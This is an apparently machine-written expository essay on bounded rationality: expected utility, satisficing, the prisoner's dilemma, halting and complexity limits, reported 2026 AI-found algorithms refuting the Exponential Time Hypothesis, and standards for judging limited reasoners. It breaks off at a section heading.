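# Bounded reasoners: why no real intelligence is perfect, what extra ability is worth, and how limited agents cooperate or fight

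## What perfect reasoning would require

Bounded rationality is decision-making by an agent with limited time, memory, computing power or information. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes and what it aims at, such as a shopper, a company or a chess program. Every real agent is bounded, but the standard theory of rational choice describes a perfectly rational one, which always chooses the action with the highest expected utility and does all its reasoning instantly and without error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who also helped to found artificial intelligence, introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957 as shorthand for a plan to replace this ideal with something closer to a real agent. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have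 worked on that plan ever since, and in most of their proposals they either borrow from the old ideal or dispute it.

### The ideal, step by step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She lists her options (umbrella, no umbrella) and the states of the world she can't control (rain, no rain). Each pairing of an option with a state produces an outcome, and she gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much she wants it. She might give 10 to a dry walk with her hands free, 6 to a walk with the umbrella whatever the weather, and 0 to a soaking. Then she gives each state a probability, perhaps 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain. These probabilities have to be coherent, which here means that neither is negative and the two add up to 1.

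The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(option) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the option in that state)

| | No rain (0.7) | Rain (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |

She takes the maximum and leaves the umbrella at home. The two options tie when the chance of rain is 0.4, so she should do the same for any lower chance.

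Now she looks out of the window and sees dark clouds. Suppose such clouds come before 80% of wet afternoons and 20% of dry ones. Her new probability of rain should equal her old probability of rain given clouds, a rule called conditionalisation. This probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. Going without the umbrella is now worth only 3.7, so she takes it.

She could have worked out in advance what looking was worth. Clouds will appear 38% of the time, and she'll then take the umbrella and get 6. The rest of the time she'll leave it and average about 9. Her overall average is 7.9, compared with 7 if she decides without looking. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent of this kind always seeks evidence that may bear on its decision, provided the evidence is free.

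The utilities can be worked out from the walker's preferences among gambles. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested this method in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built a theory on it in 1944. We can set the best outcome at 10 and the worst at 0. If the walker is indifferent between a sure walk with the umbrella and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, then the umbrella walk has a utility of 6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. One condition is that she can compare any two options, and another is that her preferences don't run in circles. Someone who prefers A to C, C to B and B to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option she started with and less money.

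People do break the conditions, sometimes even after reflection. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second means that it is smaller. Some theorists think these preferences are irrational, while others reject the theory, and there are now several rival theories. Expected utility remains the prevailing account of how to pursue one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Whether anyone could live up to it is a separate question from whether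 it is the right ideal.

### What the ideal takes for granted

The example gave the walker only two options. A real walker might have others, such as wearing a raincoat or taking a bus, and never think of them. An agent who suspects that her table is missing something can roughly allow for it, but she can't calculate the expected utility of an option she hasn't thought of. This is a problem for every current theory of how people ought to choose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

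The ideal also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what she believes. This follows from requiring her probabilities to be coherent. Anything true by logic must get probability 1, and if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. So an agent who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, gave the example of someone betting on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking, and suspected, but could not show, that the attempt would lead to paradox.

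Good later suggested a way around this by imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but won't tell. The bettor can then be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows. The idea is ingenious, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it changes the subject from the digit to a guessing game about the digit.

The ideal also assumes that calculation takes no time or effort. Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), remarked that questions of computational efficiency don't arise for an omniscient being. They do arise for any real reasoner, such as the travelling salesman in his example, who wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The salesman has all the information he needs, and a best route exists. But twenty cities allow about 60 million billion round trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need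 almost two years. Other methods are far faster than checking every trip, so Simon argued that for a problem like this, a useful theory of rationality is a theory of good procedures.

### Simon's objection

Simon first ran into the problem in 1934–35, while studying how the city of Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department managed them jointly and seemed to agree on what they were for, but they argued constantly over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money from one to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. The managers couldn't do this because nobody could measure what a dollar of either one produced, and the two sides pictured playgrounds differently. The public works man saw a patch of green in a grey city, while the recreation man saw a place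 where children played with adults to help them. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the theory of bounded rationality back to that puzzle.

Simon proposed an alternative in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people facing choices of any complexity perform, or even could perform, the calculations the classical theory requires. In his simpler procedure, the agent sets a level of acceptability, which psychologists call an aspiration level, searches through the options one at a time, and stops at the first that meets it. Simon soon named this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

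His example was a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. As an invented illustration, suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the house must go by the third day. A perfect reasoner works backwards from the third day, when he'll take whatever comes, $15,000 on average. On the second day he should therefore refuse anything less than that. This makes reaching the second day worth $16,000, so on the first day he should hold out for $18,000. He averages $16,667. The satisficer, who takes the first offer of $15,000 or more, averages $16,333, which is 2% less, but he never has to think about the odds.

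The result depends on the minimum he sets. At $12,000, he would accept the first offer every time and average only $15,000. Simon's answer was that aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they aren't, though he admitted that this principle was vague.

Eight moves by each side from a middle-game chess position allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon tried two such positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won game rather than for the best move, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Engineers now combine the two approaches in machine learning. For example, they might train a classifier to be as accurate as possible while keeping its running time and false alarm rate within set limits.

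Economists had two replies to Simon. One was that satisficing is really maximising with the cost of search included. In 1961 George Stigler built an influential theory on that idea, in which the buyer of a second-hand car searches until the expected gain from looking further no longer covers the cost. Simon had already shown that the mathematics works, but he objected that the searcher would have to estimate those costs and gains in a situation that was already too complicated for him. A house seller who wants the optimal price, for example, needs to know the odds of every offer on every future day.

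The other reply came from Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that unrealistic assumptions do no harm if the predictions are correct. Simon could cite Gary Becker, a firm believer in maximising, who had shown that under almost any decision rule, sensible or foolish, people tend to buy less of a thing when its price rises, because the price changes what they can afford. The classical theory's most familiar success, predicting this fall in demand, therefore doesn't show whether people maximise or satisfice. Simon also said that nobody has to rely on market totals, because researchers can watch people decide.

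### Ignorance, incapacity and error

Agents fall short of the ideal in different ways. The walker who hasn't looked out of the window lacks information, and more time or computing power wouldn't supply it. A chess player has all the information, since the whole position is on the board and the rules settle which side can force a win. But the player lacks the time or computing power to work it out. Simon's dictionary entry *Rationality, bounded* (2008) defines bounded rationality by both limits, of knowledge and of computational capacity.

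People sometimes reason badly even when they have the means to reason well. In one well-known experiment, subjects watch a random sequence of two symbols, 70% X and 30% O, and earn a reward each time they correctly guess the next symbol. Guessing X every time takes no effort and is right 70% of the time, but hardly anyone does it. People instead guess X about 70% of the time, which makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists.

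Even this case isn't clear-cut. The subjects act as though the sequence had a pattern and try to extend it. Outside a laboratory, sequences often do have one, so the same habit may serve people well there. For this sort of reason, the psychologists Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) study how well a habit of mind fits the environment in which someone uses it, rather than treating bounded rationality as a catalogue of errors. Still, the subjects do lose 12 points of accuracy, and a shortage of facts or computing power doesn't explain the loss.

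### When the outcome depends on someone else

The walker's expectations don't affect whether it rains, but they can affect what other agents do. Game theory studies choices in which each agent's result depends on what the others choose. Its most famous case is the prisoner's dilemma, which grew out of work by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Two players each choose, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

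| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gives a player 4 rather than 3. If the other defects, it gives 1 rather than 0. So each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Neither has to be clever to get there, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) makes clear, each needs to know only his own payoffs.

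Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both players defect, each gets 1, and a player who switches alone drops to 0. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and either can get 4 by defecting. If only one defects, the cooperator gets 0 and can get 1 by defecting too, so no other outcome is stable. The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) for any number of players, each with a finite list of strategies.

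Two perfect reasoners who both know they will play exactly 100 rounds will defect in every round, even though repeated play lets a player punish a defection in the next round. In round 100, there is no next round, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning runs back to round 1. This is backward induction, the method the house seller used. They collect 100 points each, while steady cooperation would have earned them 300 each.

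The argument assumes far more about the players than the one for the single game did. In round 100, a player needs only to look at her own payoffs. In round 99, she must also be sure that her partner will reason correctly in round 100, and in round 98 she must be sure that her partner is sure of the same thing about her. By round 1, she is relying on 99 such steps. The argument is also incomplete, because if her partner cooperates in round 1, which it rules out, it gives her no basis for predicting what will happen next.

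Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind 100 times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. Nash, who commented on a draft of their report, thought that people can't reason back through so many moves. He also saw that the argument depends on a known last round. If another round is always possible, each player can threaten to defect forever after a single betrayal. With these payoffs, that threat is enough to sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least one in three.

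Nash's remark explains why two people did well by pointing to a defect of human reasoning, which shows why limits deserve study in their own right. Someone who wants to advise, build or deal with a limited agent has to find out where its reasoning fails, such as how many rounds back it can think. They need a fair standard to judge it by, since nobody deserves blame for not knowing a remote digit of π. One candidate is bounded optimality, which means running the best program the agent's hardware can run. They also have to work out what extra ability is worth, and its worth can be negative. Two players who had been cooperating for 100 rounds could lose 200 points each if both then learned to carry the induction all the way back. And they have to predict what agents will do when they meet if they can't carry the induction that far, perhaps because they have too little memory to count the rounds.

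## Finding out what an agent cannot work out

When asking what an agent can't work out, it saves effort to start with the limits that bind every machine. Some questions have no general method of solution. Others have one, but running it would take more energy or time than the agent could ever have. Some depend on evidence the agent lacks. Whether the agent can answer the remaining questions depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists had to revise part of their account of that growth in October 2026, when AI models disproved one of its main hypotheses.

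### Questions that no program can settle

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then build a program D that takes the text of any program as input and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it, so H is wrong about D, and no such H can exist.

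Many particular cases are still easy. A program that counts to ten, for example, will clearly stop. The result is also weaker for real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so if it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. A second machine could detect this by counting the steps, but with only 1,000 bits the wait could be about 10³⁰¹ steps. The second machine also needs more memory than the first, because it has to store both a copy of the first machine and the step count.

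That need for a larger machine is a problem for an agent that wants to model its own world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head, because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and can't store a detailed model of it. An agent with n bits of memory can tell apart at most 2ⁿ states of the world. If the world consists of those n bits plus one more, it has 2ⁿ⁺¹ states, so the agent must treat some different states as the same. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, avoids the problem only because it is outside its world, like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so none of those environments can contain it.

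Turing's trick also rules out a perfect predictor of other agents. If B can run a copy of A's predictor, B can see what A predicts and do the opposite. If A and B each try to simulate the other in full, neither simulation finishes.

Self-knowledge can even make a choice worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It has its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent proved this, it would take the $5. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the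 statement would make it true. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, the statement itself is then provable. So an agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5, while one that gives up early takes the $10.

An agent can still assign sensible probabilities to statements it can't prove, as a method called logical induction does for mathematics.

### Energy and distance

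In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the least heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit. It is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's chips use thousands of times more energy per operation.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An agent with the same power and temperature could erase at most 20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) bits per second, or about 7 × 10²¹. If it had started at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, it could have erased at most about 3 × 10³⁹ bits by now. Savage's bettor wanted a remote digit of π, and any digit can be computed in principle. But every known method takes at least about n steps to find the nth digit. If each step erases a bit, the 10⁶⁰th digit is out of her reach.

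Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can get around Landauer's limit by keeping its intermediate results and later running its steps backwards, instead of erasing anything. So 3 × 10³⁹ limits how much an agent can erase, not how much it can think. Bennett's method requires extra steps and memory, though, and an agent that keeps taking in new observations eventually has to erase old ones.

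The speed of light limits what an agent can gain by adding hardware. Light travels 10 centimetres in the time a 3-gigahertz processor takes for one step. The processor can fetch data within that step only if the memory is within 5 centimetres, because the signal has to travel there and back. A computer the size of the Earth could store a great deal, but a single processor would complete over 100 million steps in the roughly 42 milliseconds a signal would take to cross it. An agent therefore has to trade size against fast communication between its parts.

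### Evidence the agent hasn't got

Unlimited computing wouldn't help an agent that has too little data. Suppose a mushroom picker sorts mushrooms by ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 kinds, and wants a rule that labels each kind edible or poisonous. After she has learned the truth about 1,000 kinds, 24 remain, and 2²⁴ rules (nearly 17 million) still fit everything she knows. For any one of the remaining kinds, half of those rules label it edible. She can choose between the labels only by relying on some expectation, perhaps that mushrooms with similar features tend to be alike in edibility. Her guesses will be good if that expectation holds in the woods where she picks.

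Finding out is harder when outcomes depend on chance. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever coin it is, takes about 27,000 tosses. The true hypothesis may also be missing from the agent's list. When the walker updated on the clouds, she started from a full set of possibilities and ruled some out. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Emmy can't hold even one complete and correct description of her world, so she can't start from a set that is sure to contain the truth.

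### The cost of checking 140 beliefs

Now take an agent that has all the information and a method that is certain to work. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1986) asked how much computation it would take to check one's beliefs for consistency, which a logically omniscient agent could do with none. Suppose a person's beliefs are compounds such as "if A then B" or "C or D", built from 140 basic claims, none of which settles any other. The textbook method is a truth table, which has a row for every way of making the basic claims true or false. The beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. One claim needs two rows and each further claim doubles the number, so 140 claims need 2¹⁴⁰ rows, or about 1.4 × 10⁴².

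*Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mistakenly gives the same figure, 1.4 tredecillion, as the number of pairs of beliefs to check. There are only 9,730 pairs among 140 beliefs (140 × 139 / 2), and a person checking one a minute would finish in about four working weeks. But checking pairs isn't enough, because beliefs can be inconsistent together even when every pair is consistent, as with "Ann or Bob is at home", "Ann is out" and "Bob is out".

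According to the encyclopedia, an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years for the full check. That implies a speed of about 2 × 10²⁴ rows per second, roughly a million times what today's largest machines could do. If the 20-watt agent had started at the Big Bang and erased one bit per row, it would just have finished the table for 131 claims, and adding one more claim would double the time needed.

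The truth table is hopeless by these figures, but there are other methods. Suppose that each belief has the form "A or B or not C", with at most three basic claims in it. Checking whether such beliefs are consistent is called 3-SAT. Before 2026, the best methods with a guarantee took very roughly 1.31ⁿ steps for n claims, rather than 2ⁿ. For 140 claims that is about 2 × 10¹⁶ steps, which a large supercomputer can do in less than a second. The growth is still exponential, though, and at about 360 claims the faster method needs about 10⁴² steps, as many as the truth table needs for 140.

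Computer scientists classify problems by this kind of growth. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer has only 44,850 pairs to check, but there are far too many groups of 300 to find the list by trying them all. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. The friends problem, 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem are all NP-hard. Most computer scientists think that P and NP are different and that no fast method exists for any of these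 problems, but nobody has proved it.

The walker's reasoning about the clouds also becomes NP-hard when there are many connected causes instead of one. Suppose we have any set of 3-SAT beliefs about n basic claims, and a fair coin decides whether each claim is true. The probability that every belief comes out true is the number of truth-table rows that make them all true, divided by 2ⁿ, so it is above zero exactly when the beliefs are consistent. Anyone who could always calculate such probabilities exactly could therefore do Cherniak's check. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which are a compact way of storing many connected probabilities. A perfectly rational agent has to do exact inference before it can calculate an expected utility.

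### The cost of finding an equilibrium

We need a different measure of difficulty for finding an equilibrium in a game. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players may choose at random, as people do in rock-paper-scissors. The usual methods for proving NP-hardness depend on asking whether a solution exists, so they don't work for a problem that always has one.

The standard comparison is with a maze of up to 2ᵐ rooms. Each room has at most one door in and one door out, and a short program works out where any given room's doors lead. You start in a room with a door out but no door in. The path from there must end in another room. You can find that room by walking, but the walk may pass through an astronomical number of rooms, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. PPAD is the class of problems that can be converted into this one. Chen and Deng proved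 that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, which means it is exactly as hard as finding the end of the path.

Finding an equilibrium can be hard even in games that look very simple. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games in which every payoff is a win or a loss and wins are rare. An algorithm can find an equilibrium quickly if each row and column of a player's payoff table has at most two wins, but if three are allowed, even finding a close approximation is PPAD-hard.

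Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) observe in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* that, after seven decades of trying, nobody has found a learning rule that is quick to compute at each step and reaches an equilibrium in every game. This casts doubt on economists' frequent reply that players don't need to calculate an equilibrium because they will learn their way to one. The researchers show that rules which reach an equilibrium do exist for almost all games. But they prove that, for three families of such rules, computing the steps easily would overturn standard beliefs in complexity theory. They only conjecture the same conclusion for learning rules in general. Predictions of behaviour based on working out the equilibrium may be wrong, because the players may never reach it.

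### The hypothesis that fell in October 2026

If P and NP are different, 3-SAT has no polynomial algorithm, but the best algorithm could still be much faster than exponential. One that took 2^√n steps for n claims would not be polynomial, yet for 10,000 claims it would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2^(10,000). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which rules out such an algorithm. According to ETH, there is some constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some inputs. Researchers have since derived hundreds of results from it. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of a stronger version of the hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

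AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved both versions ten years later. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). Each company also produced a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

In both algorithms the exponent is at most a constant times n × (log log n) / √(log n). The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any c proposed for ETH, but it shrinks extremely slowly. Without the constant, and with logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 0.97 for a million claims, 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.32 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

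Many other problems can be converted into 3-SAT without growing much, so the faster 3-SAT algorithm speeds them up too. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of Vertex Cover, the problem of guarding every street in a town by posting as few guards as possible at the junctions. Problems whose solution must form one connected piece don't clearly benefit. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) records that other conjectures about the speed of everyday algorithms were refuted within the same few weeks, including one about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero.

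The best algorithm for Simon's travelling salesman problem still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, because converting the problem to 3-SAT produces too many claims for the faster 3-SAT algorithm to help, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) found a more general speed-up in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*. If a machine can check a proposed answer in t steps, a computer can search for one in about 2^(t/√(log t)) steps rather than 2ᵗ, ignoring constants. This doesn't help the salesman either, because just reading the distances between n cities takes far more than n steps.

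The results that relied on ETH mostly need only small repairs. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out any algorithm with an exponent of n⁰·⁹⁹, or n to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because dividing n by √(log n) reduces the exponent less than any such power does. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old lower bounds follow from the Satisfiability Hypothesis with a tiny loss in the exponent. The hypothesis remains plausible, though some researchers have been wary of it since October, and *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) describes an equivalent hypothesis as open to debate.

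P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". AI models have also proved that some calculations are hard. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded that problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. It concerns only calculations made of additions and multiplications, and solving it doesn't settle P versus NP.

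### How large an input has to be

The new algorithms from Anthropic and OpenAI are useless for any input that could exist. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm where he could, then calculated how large a problem has to be before it beats the best earlier algorithms. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large an input has to be before OpenAI's two algorithms do anything other than try every possibility.

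| Algorithm | No gain below | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, with as many beliefs as basic claims | about 2⁴²⁰ beliefs | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic's, for any 3-SAT problem | about 2^(8.6 billion) claims | Majdoddin |
| OpenAI's faster version | 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ claims and beliefs | Szeider |
| OpenAI's main version | 2^(10 billion) claims | Szeider |

The observable universe contains something like 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so nobody could write down even the smallest of these problems.

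Anthropic's algorithm turns the problem into a network of connected tables, merges groups of tables, and repeats the process on the merged network. Each level of repetition multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2 but squares the number of tables needed, which is why the sizes are so large. The algorithm beats the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT only if the exponent falls to about a ten-thousandth of its value for trying every possibility. That takes about 27 levels, and squaring 2 twenty-seven times gives a number with 40 million digits. Majdoddin proved that no algorithm of the same general design, however well tuned, could gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ claims.

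The hardness of approximate equilibria rests on a separate hypothesis, which the new algorithms don't refute. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than some small fixed amount by switching strategies. An algorithm from 2003 finds one in about n^(log n) steps for a game with n strategies per player. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2017) showed that no algorithm can do much better if "ETH for PPAD" is true. This hypothesis says that finding the other end of the line takes about 2ⁿ steps when the program that describes the maze has size n. Here "about" allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of any power of log n. The October algorithms shrink their exponent by a factor of less than log n, so the hypothesis would survive even if somebody achieved the same saving for the maze. Refuting it would take a much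 larger saving, such as an exponent of n⁰·⁹. The hardness of PPAD also has support that doesn't come from 3-SAT, since papers cited in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) tie it to problems that cryptographers rely on being hard.

So a theorem about very large inputs can change while the abilities of every actual machine stay the same. Machines can also get better at a problem without any change in the theory. 3-SAT is as hard as anything in NP, yet engineers routinely solve versions of it with huge numbers of claims when they check the designs of computer chips. Their programs guess a value for one claim, work out the consequences, and, when they reach a contradiction, record a new rule that stops them from repeating that combination of guesses. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026)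 that no version of the October algorithm will ever beat these programs in practice. Anyone assessing a real agent has to measure its performance on the sizes and kinds of problem it will meet.

### Whether any real intelligence could be perfect

Reasoning well is NP-hard, but on its own this is a weak argument that no real intelligence can be perfect, because it depends on P and NP being different, which mathematicians are far from proving. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* points out that no one has yet shown that any problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input.

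A better argument doesn't need that assumption. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used a version of Turing's trick to prove that a machine with substantially more time can solve problems that no machine with less time can. A bookmaker with a large computer could therefore offer bets on what certain programs will output. However good an agent is, there are programs whose output it can't work out before the betting deadline, though a perfectly rational agent would make the right bet. So every finite agent falls short of perfect rationality in some possible situation. The usual objections all rely on the fact that such a situation may never come up.

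Hardness results describe the worst case, and an agent may never meet it. This objection is serious, but it is weaker when the agent faces a rival than when it faces nature. Fortnow remarks that, outside of breaking codes, we are running out of real-world problems for which we would still need P to equal NP. Codes are an important exception because people generate encryption keys at random, and even a typical key is hard to break. An opponent who understands an agent's methods can also look for the cases that defeat them.

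A good approximation is often enough, as it was for the house seller, who lost only 2% by satisficing. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating conditional probabilities is NP-hard. Let F be the event that n coin tosses make all the beliefs true. An agent can estimate the probability of F by tossing the n coins 10,000 times and counting how often F happens, and the estimate will usually be within one percentage point. Now suppose the agent learns that either F or G has happened, where G is the event that 2n other coins all landed heads, and it has to estimate how likely F is given this information. If the beliefs are consistent, F had a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ, which is far greater than G's, so the answer is almost 1. If they are inconsistent, the answer is 0. Any estimate that is off by less than a half therefore shows whether the beliefs are consistent,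 which solves 3-SAT. The difficulty comes from conditioning on a rare event, which real agents do whenever something surprising happens.

Approximation helps more with some problems than with others. A simple method for Vertex Cover repeatedly finds a street with no guard and posts one at each end. It never uses more than twice as many guards as necessary. Theorists had shown that guaranteeing any fixed ratio below two is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in autumn 2026, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). For equilibria, *Pure-Circuit* (2022) reviews results showing that approximation is PPAD-hard even in two-player games when the permitted error has to shrink as the game grows. Two-player games with a fixed error are easier because of the n^(log n) algorithm, but it could still take around 10³⁰ steps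 when each player has 1,000 strategies.

Some small domains allow perfection. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, and a child can learn never to lose. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their program can't lose at checkers, and more intelligence wouldn't improve its result against a perfect opponent. There are also fast, exact methods for solving two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as long as the table of payoffs is small enough to write out. Backward induction through 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma takes only 100 trivial steps, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain why people fail to carry it through.

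So no agent that has to deal with whatever comes up can be perfect, though some agents with a narrow job can be. The open-ended agent would still be imperfect even if P turned out to equal NP. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would make it easy to check beliefs for consistency and to find equilibria, at least approximately where the exact probabilities have no finite form. It would also make most probabilities easy to approximate well, though nobody knows whether it would make them easy to compute exactly. But the halting problem would remain unsolvable, and the mushroom picker would still have 17 million rules that fit her evidence. The algorithm might also be too slow to use. One that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would count as fast in theory, but it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps for just ten claims.

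Chess, too, would stay hard even if P equaled NP. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that if the rules are extended to boards of any size, the time needed to decide which side can force a win grows exponentially with the size of the board. Their proof doesn't cover the ordinary board of 64 squares, which is a single fixed case, and nothing in complexity theory rules out a machine that plays perfectly on it.

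## Choosing a standard for judging a limited reasoner

Suppose a chess player with three minutes left on her clock misses a winning move. She has fallen short of perfect play, as everyone does. We could still ask whether she used the three minutes well, whether her way of playing suits a human brain, or whether she is learning from her losses. Theorists have proposed different standards for these questions, and a player can meet one while failing another.

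| Standard | An agent meets it by | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | always choosing the option with the highest expected utility, instantly | to measure what an agent's limits cost it |
| Type II rationality | getting the most from each decision after paying for the thinking | to judge the thinking behind a single decision |
| Bounded optimality | running the best program its hardware can run | to design or compare programs for a known machine and task |
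| Resource rationality | using the mental strategy with the best balance of accuracy and effort | to explain how people think |
| Ecological rationality | using a rule that works well in its surroundings | to choose a simple rule when data are scarce |
| Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality | learning, in the long run, not to lose out to any efficient strategy for betting or choosing | to judge a learner whose problems involve logic or its own choices |

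### Getting closer to perfection

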